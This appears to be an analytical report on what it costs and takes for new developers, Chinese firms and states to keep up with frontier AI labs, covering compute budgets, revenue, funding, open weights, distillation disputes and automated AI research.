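A new developer has few users, so the budget puts 80% of the computing into research, and 15% of that research computing into final training runs. It includes salaries averaging $5 million each for 30 experienced researchers and $1 million each for 300 other researchers and engineers. Both salaries are guesses. Other costs, such as data, security, sales and offices, are 15% of the total, the same share as at Z.ai.

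| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.4 billion |
| Experiments, failed runs and computing to prepare data | $2.4 billion |
| Serving users | $0.7 billion |
| Staff | $0.5 billion |
| Other costs | $0.7 billion |
| Total | $4.7 billion |

The total would be about $2 billion with 100,000 chips at $1.50 an hour each, and about $16 billion with 500,000 chips at $3.00. We can check the number of chips against Z.ai's spending on research computing in the first half of 2025, which would rent about 21,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour. If its chip count grows as fast as the world's stock from then on, Z.ai will have about 130,000 at the end of 2026, near the low end of the range. An entrant that learns as much from the leaders as Z.ai does could probably manage on about $3 billion.

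Reaching the frontier costs far more. Judging by xAI's record, an entrant would need 1.9 million H100-equivalents. At the same price, these would cost $33 billion a year excluding salaries, nearly as much as OpenAI's total spending in 2025.

An entrant's budget also has to grow, because the number of chips it needs roughly triples each year. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of hardware progress implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. Together these would multiply the computing bill by about 2.2 a year, close to the historical rate of 2.4. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Rental prices rose in 2026, so the near-term figure may be above 2.4.

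### Why sales matter as much as investors

A developer that earns more from its models than it spends on computing can pay for the next model itself. Anthropic reached that point this year. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned about two-thirds of a dollar for every dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, a ratio of about two to one, as Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* from the company's filing for a stock-market listing. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in net cash in the first half of the year.

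The leaders' advantage builds on itself because better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which helps to make better models. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, find that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, which makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, but that difference is far too small to explain the growth. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese ones and Mistral, was below $1 billion at the last count. So far, the industry's growth has not spread revenue to newcomers. Developments Today's *The AI market is growing fast and narrowing at the top* cites an estimate that 34 AI start-ups earn nearly $80 billion a year, and that OpenAI and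 Anthropic take 89% of it.

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If that share holds for the August figure, the six earn about $10.5 billion a year in total, an average of less than $2 billion each. That revenue includes consumer apps, access to models, systems for companies and governments, licences, and AI's indirect contribution to cloud and advertising sales. An average firm among the six could pay for a modest close follower out of its AI revenue if it spent the money on nothing else, but not for a frontier developer.

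Part of the reason is the home market. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that domestic revenue from text models is weak and that Chinese customers pay readily only for video generation, so Chinese developers increasingly depend on sales abroad. They also have less capital and a smaller pool of domestic profits than their American rivals (Fortune, June 2026).

*Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months. Customers evidently move to the newest models quickly. An entrant six months behind is therefore selling models comparable to those the leader's customers have mostly stopped buying, so it has to compete on price. The percentage may overstate customers' preference for new models, because a company can steer customers to them and retire the old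 ones.

Kedrosky expects models to become more alike. That would help a follower win customers, but would also make it harder for anyone to charge a premium.

Moonshot is the strongest evidence against the view that a developer needs large sales to keep up. Fortune (2026) reported in July that its Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at least six months earlier than Anthropic's chief executive had expected, although Moonshot's revenue was probably below $1 billion a year. American companies also began using Chinese models to cut their AI bills, according to the same report. A developer can evidently reach the frontier, or come close, on very little revenue. It is unclear whether one can do so for several generations in a row, because Moonshot has been near the frontier for only a few months.

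### Funding rounds and listings

Investors can cover the gap while an entrant's sales are small, as they did for the present leaders. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion. According to a Financial Times report that Sacra cites, OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it receives from 2026 to 2030. But investors supply such sums because sales are growing so fast, so a company with little revenue also has a harder time raising money.

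The table compares some recent rounds with the $4.7 billion budget, as if its costs never grew.

| Company | Source of money | Amount | Time it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors, March 2026 | $122 billion | 26 years |
| Anthropic | Private investors, May 2026 | $65 billion | 14 years |
| Reflection AI | Private investors, October 2025 | $2 billion | 5 months |
| Mistral | Private investors, September 2025 | about $2 billion | 5 months |
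| MiniMax | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | about $620 million | 7 weeks |
| Z.ai | Hong Kong listing, January 2026 | about $560 million | 6 weeks |

The last column shows how far an ordinary start-up round is from paying for a close follower. Two billion dollars, a very large sum for a company without a product, would last less than half a year at that rate of spending. The column doesn't predict when any of the companies will run out of money, because they can raise more and the smaller ones have other funds.

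Stock market listings may widen the gap. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, Anthropic filed to list in October, and Parekh says OpenAI should follow next year. Tully reports that Anthropic's listing is expected to raise about $100 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised.

The leaders' position is less safe than these sums suggest. Anthropic has signed seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and it must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts all of its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, considers it an open question whether the company can grow fast enough to pay for its commitments. Growth slowed in the third quarter, though it was still 45%. If a leader's sales disappointed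 badly, investors would probably become warier of every AI company, including entrants. It could also put many chips on the rental market at lower prices, which would help a state-funded entrant.

### Meta and the limits of money

Meta has more money than any start-up and doesn't depend on selling models. Its advertising business paid for about $72 billion of capital spending in 2025, and its frontier lab had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, roughly as many as Anthropic. If money and chips were enough, Meta and Anthropic should now have models of similar quality.

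A large budget doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the same index, with a tiny fraction of Meta's budget. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's expensive hiring in 2025 did bring it to within about two months of the frontier by April 2026, but it apparently hasn't stayed that close.

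The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta, because Artificial Analysis scored the standard Muse Wonder rather than the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Meta also seems to care about cost, since its smaller Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's cost per task. A company that wants to offer AI to billions of users of free apps may reasonably prefer a cheap model to the best one. The estimate of Meta's chips is also uncertain.

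Even so, a gap of 21 points is hard to attribute to a shortage of capital. The more likely causes are the team's experience of working together, its choice of research directions and the company's priorities, and another $10 billion would do little to improve any of them quickly. Meta's money does allow it to fall behind, replace its team and try again, whereas Adept and Inflection each lost their founders to a larger company after one attempt.

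### How long a state could pay

Governments have a new reason to spend on AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in June 2026, the American government required Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners its two most advanced models. Anthropic then withdrew the models everywhere, and users in allied countries lost access without warning. A government that wants to avoid that risk may accept losses on AI that no investor would.

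The cost depends mostly on how fast frontier spending grows. The table starts from the $4.7 billion budget and assumes the state's developer sells nothing.

| Year | Cost if spending multiplies by 2.4 a year | Cost if it multiplies by 1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 2 | $11 billion | $7 billion |
| 3 | $27 billion | $11 billion |
| 4 | $65 billion | $16 billion |
| 5 | $156 billion | $24 billion |
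| Total | $264 billion | $62 billion |

A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a government's savings, is the most obvious source of such money. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has a little over $900 billion. If it earned 5% a year, it could spend about $45 billion annually without shrinking, which would cover the first three years at the faster rate but not the fourth. At the slower rate, it could pay for all five years and probably many more. If it tried to match xAI's share of the world's chips, computing costs would start at $33 billion and multiply by 2.4 each year, and the fund would be nearly gone after four years.

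A fund can spend less on one project than its size suggests. Much of the Saudi fund's money is in domestic companies and building projects that are hard to sell. Norway's fund is about twice as large, but it has to invest abroad, and the government already relies on its returns for a large part of the national budget. Oil states can also lose income when they need it. Epoch AI said in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

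A country without such a fund would have to pay out of taxes or borrowing. The $65 billion needed in the fourth year is about as much as France's defence budget for 2026. The American clean-energy programme that backed Solyndra committed about $34 billion in loan guarantees and grants in under four years, and borrowers later repaid most of the loans. This developer would cost $108 billion over its first four years, and with no sales it could repay none of it. A legislature might approve the first year's spending without much difficulty, but it would then have to more than double the sum every year for a model that was still behind the best foreign ones.

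A rich state could therefore probably fund a close follower for about three years with no sales, long enough for several generations of models. After that, the follower would need either paying customers or a slower-moving frontier. The state can add customers by buying from its own developer and requiring public agencies to use the models, but it has little control over the frontier's pace, which depends largely on how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue grows.

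## Testing the shortcuts: copying, open weights and automated research

The $4.7 billion budget for a close follower is for an entrant that does its own research and trains its own model from random weights. Few entrants have to do all of that, because they can download a finished model, train their own on a stronger model's answers, or wait until today's abilities become cheap. Some also hope that AI systems will soon do the work of researchers they can't hire.

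### Starting from somebody else's weights

An entrant that downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a pretraining run without the chips, text or experienced staff behind it. It can then use post-training to adapt the model to a language, an industry or a government's needs, as the developers of the Emirati model K2 Think did. The adapted model is often good enough. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that the five models with the most weekly traffic on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, and that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks open models are probably the only way for most wealthy countries to get a foothold in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself.

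A free base model that replaced every final training run would cut the $4.7 billion budget by less than 9%, because those runs cost $0.4 billion. Most of the money goes on experiments. The entrant could also cancel its pretraining experiments, but then its staff would never learn to plan a large run, and it would need somebody else to publish the next base model.

Companies can change their minds about publishing weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote an essay favouring open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation closed, at least at first, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Alibaba has also moved towards closed models, while Baidu began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success. Open weights also usually come without the training data, and this omission matters more as models are trained on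 more data. Epoch AI found in 2025 that training data per parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold each year since 2022.

This route produces followers because the delays add up. Suppose the best open-weight model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out, and an entrant spends two months on post-training. Unless that work gains ground on the leaders, the new model will be six months behind, and every other newcomer can start from the same weights. Lambert thinks by far the most likely outcome is that the best open models stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones. He can imagine exceptions, such as a way to combine expert parts of models from different developers, or a hundredfold fall in training costs. He thinks such a discovery is most likely to come from China, because its laboratories openly build on each other's work.

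### What distillation transfers

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word now usually means training on the teacher's written answers. Each answer is a worked example of a skill the teacher already has.

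A model trained on a stronger model's answers can learn much of its skill if the student is large enough. DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on a set of difficult competition mathematics problems. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% after training on R1's answers, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. This method, called distillation, also needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, roughly one five-thousandth of what the largest *K2-Horizon* runs used.

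Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a developer match a model's broad abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3, for example, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Savings on a single narrow skill can be much larger, so distilled models look better on tests of the skills they copied than they are at other tasks.

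Reinforcement learning limits what a student can copy, because it has to strengthen the student's own attempts, not the teacher's. The developer needs its own chips to generate those attempts and its own practice tasks to score them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that reinforcement learning now produces the largest gains and that a teacher's answers mainly provide a cheap start. American companies pay human experts to write solutions for the same purpose, and Chinese companies could do so too, though that would cost more than copying. Zyphra also trains on other models' answers, so the writer knows the practice firsthand but has a reason to play down its importance.

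### The dispute over distillation in 2026

In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In April the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Uren doubted that the government's plan would worry China's laboratories (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

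The accusations became more specific in September, when three American security agencies named six Chinese companies and the models that each had allegedly targeted. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. China's foreign ministry rejected the charge but did not answer any of the allegations about particular companies (Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common practice in the industry (People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

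Anthropic tightened its defences in October with a function that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Zhou also reports that Washington had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation by the middle of that month.

None of this settles how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports both views, and both sides have an interest in the answer. The same Reuters investigation, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, shows that distillation is widespread in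 Chinese industry, but not how much it improves the best models.

Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. If distillation from Claude were the main reason for the followers' success, MiniMax should be closest to the frontier, but Moonshot is. Interconnects judges that DeepSeek's exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model, while those of the other two could have meaningfully improved their post-training. These companies may have used OpenAI's or Google's models far more heavily, which Anthropic couldn't see.

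Late 2026 is closer to an experiment, because American companies have made distillation harder. The Business Times, citing one person familiar with the matter, reports that better safeguards were part of the reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late. But the model is also very large, with roughly three trillion parameters. On 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which could push the release into 2027. Any slowdown from now on will therefore have at least two causes, the safeguards and the chip rule.

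DeepSeek's own researchers may have given the best available estimate. They thought that a gap of three to six months could grow to nine without distillation. Distillation would then be worth about three to six months, which in some cases is enough to separate a close follower from a distant developer, but it would not turn a company without chips or researchers into either.

### Why copies trail the original

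A firm can't train a copy on another model's answers until that model is available. If collecting the answers takes a month and the training run takes three, the copy comes out at least four months after the original. Epoch AI measured the same average lag for open-weight models in early 2026, though the match may be a coincidence. At their recent pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would release two more models in that time. They can also keep their best models for internal use or for selected customers, so outsiders can't copy them.

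Copying ideas has the same limit. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory turns a research advance into a product and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 was American, while Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months.

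Several things could break the rule:

- The student can improve on what it copied. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, the larger model whose answers had helped to train it. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, gives the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. Z.ai's next leading model was still six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber tests in October, so the advantage was probably narrow.
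- A follower can invent something that the leaders lack. DeepSeek devised methods that cut the memory a model needs and simplify reinforcement learning. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect such inventions to come faster from companies with few chips, because most computing in AI research goes to experiments.
- The leaders can slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, and defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could stop and still be ahead. A faster spread of algorithms shortens that time.

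In the last case, copying could let a follower catch up with the leader, but the follower would still need its own research to get ahead.

### Waiting for costs to fall

An entrant could also simply wait, because any fixed level of ability gets cheaper as training methods improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The average yearly improvement was

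*700^(1/7) ≈ 2.55*,

which means a fall of about 61% a year. The figure measures only how well a model predicts text, so it leaves out gains from post-training, and savings at the scale of GPT-2 may not carry over to today's models. Cheaper chips cut costs further. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

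Suppose the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A leader's training run costs $1 billion today, and its spending multiplies by 2.4 a year, the historical rate. An entrant can spend $100 million on a run each year and has access to the same methods.

| Years from now | Leader's training run | Cost of matching today's frontier | Entrant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
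| 0 | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | 14 months |
| 1 | $2.4 billion | $333 million | 19 months |
| 2 | $5.8 billion | $111 million | 25 months |
| 3 | $13.8 billion | $37 million | 30 months |

After about two years the entrant can afford a model as good as today's best, but it is further behind than when it started. The leader benefits from the same savings and spends more each year as well, so its models improve as if its budget were multiplying by 2.4 × 3 = 7.2 a year. To keep its lag steady, the entrant's budget has to grow as fast as the leader's. If the entrant always spends a tenth as much, the lag in years is

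*ln 10 / ln 7.2 ≈ 1.17*,

or 14 months. With the slower improvement of 2.55 a year, it would be 15 months.

By the same formula, if distillation cuts the computing that the entrant needs by a factor of three, the tenfold gap becomes a 3.3-fold gap and the lag falls to about seven months. A fivefold cut reduces the lag to about four months. These lags are close to those measured for Chinese developers, some of which have about a tenth of a leader's computing power, so a several-fold saving from distillation is plausible. The calculation assumes that ability depends only on computing, but Meta's experience shows that differences between teams also matter.

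Waiting therefore suits an entrant that wants a particular ability, such as translation or routine programming, and can accept getting it two years late. It does not help an entrant that wants to be near the frontier.

### When AI does the research

Automated research might change all of these calculations. One argument is that it helps newcomers by supplying the researchers they can't hire. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert AI researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. OpenAI was on course for about 6.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. An entrant with 200,000 would have about 3% as many, enough for roughly 29,000 automated researchers for every million at OpenAI. Those 29,000 would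 be about 80 times the number of people credited on DeepSeek's main papers.

The opposing argument uses the same figures. If chips can do research, the developer with the most chips has the most researchers, and OpenAI's lead over the entrant would be 34 to 1. The leaders also use their best systems before anyone else can. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows, in a model of competing firms, that a longer delay between internal use and public release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rivals can respond. An entrant would have to rent an older system from a competitor whose terms may forbid using it to build a rival model, or run an open-weight system that is months behind.

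Which argument is stronger depends partly on whether thinking can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure this with data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In its main model, researchers and computing power were strong substitutes, so more automated researchers could speed up progress even without more chips for experiments. In an alternative model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were strong complements, so extra researchers would achieve little without more chips. Four firms are too small a sample to show which result is right.

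AI already does much of the work inside the leading laboratories. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In August 2026 AI finished 26% of the company's research and development work with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March. These figures don't measure how much AI speeds up research. People still choose most of the research directions, and GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

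Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without additional people or chips if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure has been rising, but they describe their calculation as rough.

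Even 9% would be a large advantage for a leader that kept its best model to itself. Open-weight models were about 8 points behind on the index in early 2026, so a laboratory using the leading closed model instead would be more productive by a factor of

*1.09⁸ ≈ 2*.

A newcomer that can rent the leading public model avoids most of this handicap. A Chinese developer whose access is blocked may not.

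The measured lags don't yet show the leaders pulling away. Moonshot was about two months behind in October 2026, after the sharp rise in automated work at Anthropic. The gains from automation may be too recent to show, or followers may be getting similar help from AI. A lead that exists only inside the laboratories also wouldn't appear in lags between public models.

| If this is true | Entrant with chips but few researchers | Entrant with researchers but few chips |
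|---|---|---|
| Automated researchers can replace most experiments | Gains a research staff quickly, but leaders with more chips gain more | Falls behind fast |
| Research still needs large experiments | Overcomes much of its talent shortage, and its position depends on its share of chips | Loses the advantage of its people and stays behind |
| The best research systems stay inside the leading laboratories | Gains little | Falls behind, more slowly if its own systems are good |

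In all three cases, a shortage of chips does at least as much harm as it does now, while a shortage of researchers may matter less. A rich state that has secured chips but needs a research team is most likely to benefit, if it can buy access to a strong enough system. It would still need a few experienced people to judge the results.

If research sped up, a steady lag in months would also represent a larger gap in progress. Chan and colleagues cite estimates implying that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. At that pace, a follower four months behind the leader would lack as much progress as the field now makes in 40 months.

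## Finding the input that binds and forecasting by type of entrant

Even an entrant that takes every available shortcut will be short of some input, and that input differs between a start-up in San Francisco, a company in Beijing and a government in Abu Dhabi. A forecaster can find the shortage by dividing the amount of each input the entrant can get by the amount it needs.

### Dividing what an entrant can get by what it needs

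Let *aᵢ* be the amount of input *i* that the entrant can get in time, and *nᵢ* the amount it needs for the level it wants to reach. The ratio is

*rᵢ = aᵢ / nᵢ*.

If no input can replace another, the lowest ratio sets the limit:

*limit = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)*.

At the end of 2026, a close follower needs about 30 experienced core staff supported by a few hundred others, around 200,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre with enough power, and $4.7 billion a year. The money pays for the other three inputs, so it is a separate constraint only if the entrant would run out before it had customers.

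Suppose an entrant has 20 core staff, 50,000 H100-equivalents, a site with room for 100,000, and $3.5 billion. Its ratios are 0.67 for staff, 0.25 for chips, 0.5 for the site and 0.74 for money, so chips bind. Hiring ten more experienced researchers would not raise the limit. Quadrupling the chips would raise it only to 0.5, because the site has room for only twice as many chips as the entrant has now.

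Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, multiplies the quality of every step instead. A worker's skill *q* is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and expected output, leaving capital aside, is proportional to

*q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ*.

Kremer assumes that extra workers cannot make up for poor work, just as two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Multiplying the four ratios above gives 0.06, far below the 0.25 from the minimum rule, because the shortages compound. No single input binds, since a 10% improvement in any of them raises the product by 10%, but the weakest input has the most room to improve. Closing the gap in chips would quadruple the product, while closing the gap in core staff would raise it by only 50%.

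Kremer's model also predicts that the firms with the best existing teams will bid the most for another skilled worker. An entrant with a weak team would therefore have to outbid stronger firms for the same researcher, or offer something besides higher pay.

*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole economies. In one version of the model, an economy that completely lacks a required capability produces nothing. The economies with the least capability grow fastest in simple activities, but when an activity is demanding enough, economies that already have much of what it needs grow fastest. International trade data and employment data for cities in the United States and Brazil fit this prediction. Those data cover ordinary industries, but the same pattern would make it harder for complete outsiders to catch up as frontier training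 becomes more demanding.

### When one input can partly replace another

Developers can replace some chips with better researchers, who choose experiments more carefully. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how far firms change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. With *K* as the ratio for chips and *P* as the ratio for people, and equal weight on each, the entrant's position is

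*F = (½K^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*.

As *σ* approaches zero, this becomes the minimum rule. The table shows an entrant with all the researchers it needs but only a tenth of the chips.

| *σ* | Position now | After doubling its chips | After doubling its researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

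When *σ* is below 1, the entrant gains more from chips than from researchers, and the lowest ratio still identifies the binding input. At exactly 1, doubling either input helps equally. Above 1, the entrant gains more by hiring even more researchers, the input it already has plenty of, and the idea of a binding input is no longer useful.

*σ* therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence on it is poor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates it at 2.58 with one model and −0.10 with the other, and the second estimate is not statistically different from zero. Both estimates come from 27 yearly observations of how the firms changed their mix of staff and chips as wages and chip prices moved. Both also assume that research computing was one-third of training computing at every firm in every year, a figure taken from a single report about OpenAI in 2024.

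An elasticity of substitution between inputs of around 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for the next two years. Chinese developers have stayed closer to the leaders than their chips alone would suggest, which rules out zero. But if good researchers could easily replace chips, Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers up to twice the maker's price. At 0.5, an entrant with a tenth of the leader's chips reaches 0.18 of the leader's level, compared with 0.10 under the minimum rule. The rule is therefore somewhat too pessimistic, but it still identifies the input that binds.

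### Testing whether an input really binds

The thresholds behind the ratios could be wrong by a factor of several, so a forecaster needs a check that doesn't use them. The most direct check is whether one more unit of the input would shorten the entrant's lag.

Economists who advise developing countries have a similar problem. *Growth Diagnostics* (2015), by Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco, argues that a government should work on its most binding constraint and not on a long list of reforms. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, describe four signs that an input binds:

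- Its price is high.
- Investment or growth rises when more of it becomes available.
- Firms go to unusual lengths to get around the shortage.
- Firms that need little of it do better than firms that need a lot, as camels do better than hippos in a desert.

A shortage of an input doesn't prove that the input is what holds an economy back. In Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico, the average worker in 2010 had 2.2 fewer years of schooling than the average Mexican worker. If a lack of skills were holding the state back, employers should have been paying extra for skilled workers. But workers in Chiapas earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic background, and differences in school quality did not explain the gap. Something else was probably keeping employers from using the skills the state had.

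The same reasoning applies to Canada and India, which both lose more AI researchers than they gain. This suggests that a shortage of researchers isn't what keeps local developers small, since employers that badly needed researchers would presumably pay enough to keep more of them.

Chips in China show three of the four signs of a binding input. Smuggled chips cost more than the maker charges, and buyers go to the trouble of smuggling them or renting computing abroad. DeepSeek, which built its reputation on methods that need less computing, has done better than most. The new American limits on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres will test the fourth sign, whether output changes with supply. If releases slow over the next year at the companies that rented most abroad, chips were the binding input for them.

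The minimum rule has a mixed record on past entrants. It works for Mistral, which had founders with the know-how in 2023 but then lacked the money and chips to keep up, and for xAI, which had experienced founders and quickly overcame its shortage of chips. It fails for Meta in 2025. Meta had more than enough of every input that can be counted, but a count of researchers doesn't measure how well they work together. The rule would also have produced too low a forecast for DeepSeek, since few people in 2023 knew how much computing a follower could save.

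### A new firm inside the American cluster

Reflection AI, a New York company founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, is the most informative recent entrant. On 5 October 2026 it announced Beam, its first open-weight model. *Reflection AI发布开放权重模型Beam，主攻编程与推理任务* (虎嗅网, 2026), from a Chinese business site, reports that Reflection has raised more than $4 billion, about $800 million of it from Nvidia. The company pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and says it used no distillation. It then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips, generating more than 100 million practice attempts. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the weights and the methods for further training are now public.

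Reflection says that Beam competes with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on programming and multi-step tasks but trails Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. If the company's comparison is right, Beam lagged by about ten months, which barely makes Reflection a close follower. Outside testers have not yet confirmed the comparison on a broad index.

Reflection reached this level with surprisingly few chips. If a GB300 does as much arithmetic as the chips in xAI's Colossus 2, the reinforcement learning used about 26,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the minimum that a close follower seemed to need. Reflection may well have more chips than it used for that run, but the result still suggests that staying ten months behind the frontier takes much less compute than staying four months behind.

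To get closer, Reflection needs more chips. Its computing contracts with SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius are worth more than $1 billion, but Anthropic pays SpaceXAI about that much every month. Reflection has also agreed to build a 250-megawatt data centre in South Korea. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, it could hold about 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a secure place among the close followers. Money is the next limit, because the $4 billion would last about ten months at a close follower's budget.

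Reflection does have a group of customers that the leaders serve less well. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that won't or can't use Chinese models. These customers protect Reflection from some competition, as customers did for the successful clusters of the 1990s.

The evidence favours chips as the input that limits new firms, because Anthropic and xAI both moved up as their computing power grew. Meta is the best reason to doubt this for American entrants, since it has had about a million H100-equivalents and still trails badly on one major index. A start-up that suddenly received a million chips might also lack a team able to use them.

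### Chinese firms

A shortage of chips also limits Chinese developers, partly for political reasons. If the government had given a third of China's chips to one company at the end of 2025, that company would have had as many as xAI and met the threshold for the frontier. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing is holding up in Hong Kong would be enough for three typical close followers.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that China's share of the world's AI data-centre power will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031. China's share today is only about 5% when measured in H100-equivalents, because its chips do less work per watt. More electricity would therefore do little for a Chinese developer unless its chips improve.

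Revenue is the next limit, since AI sales at an average leading Chinese firm wouldn't cover a frontier developer's computing.

Moonshot is the counterexample, because it reached the frontier on public indexes with far fewer chips than the leaders. It did worse in private tests of its Kimi K3 model, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes ran these tests in July 2026. On a test of 41 recent flaws in a web browser's code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, it finished one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

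The comparison slightly favours the closed models because the testers ran them with their safeguards off. It also covers only hacking and predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the results fit a pattern in which Chinese models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. If the private tests are a better guide, Moonshot is a strong close follower, and chips are still the input that limits it.

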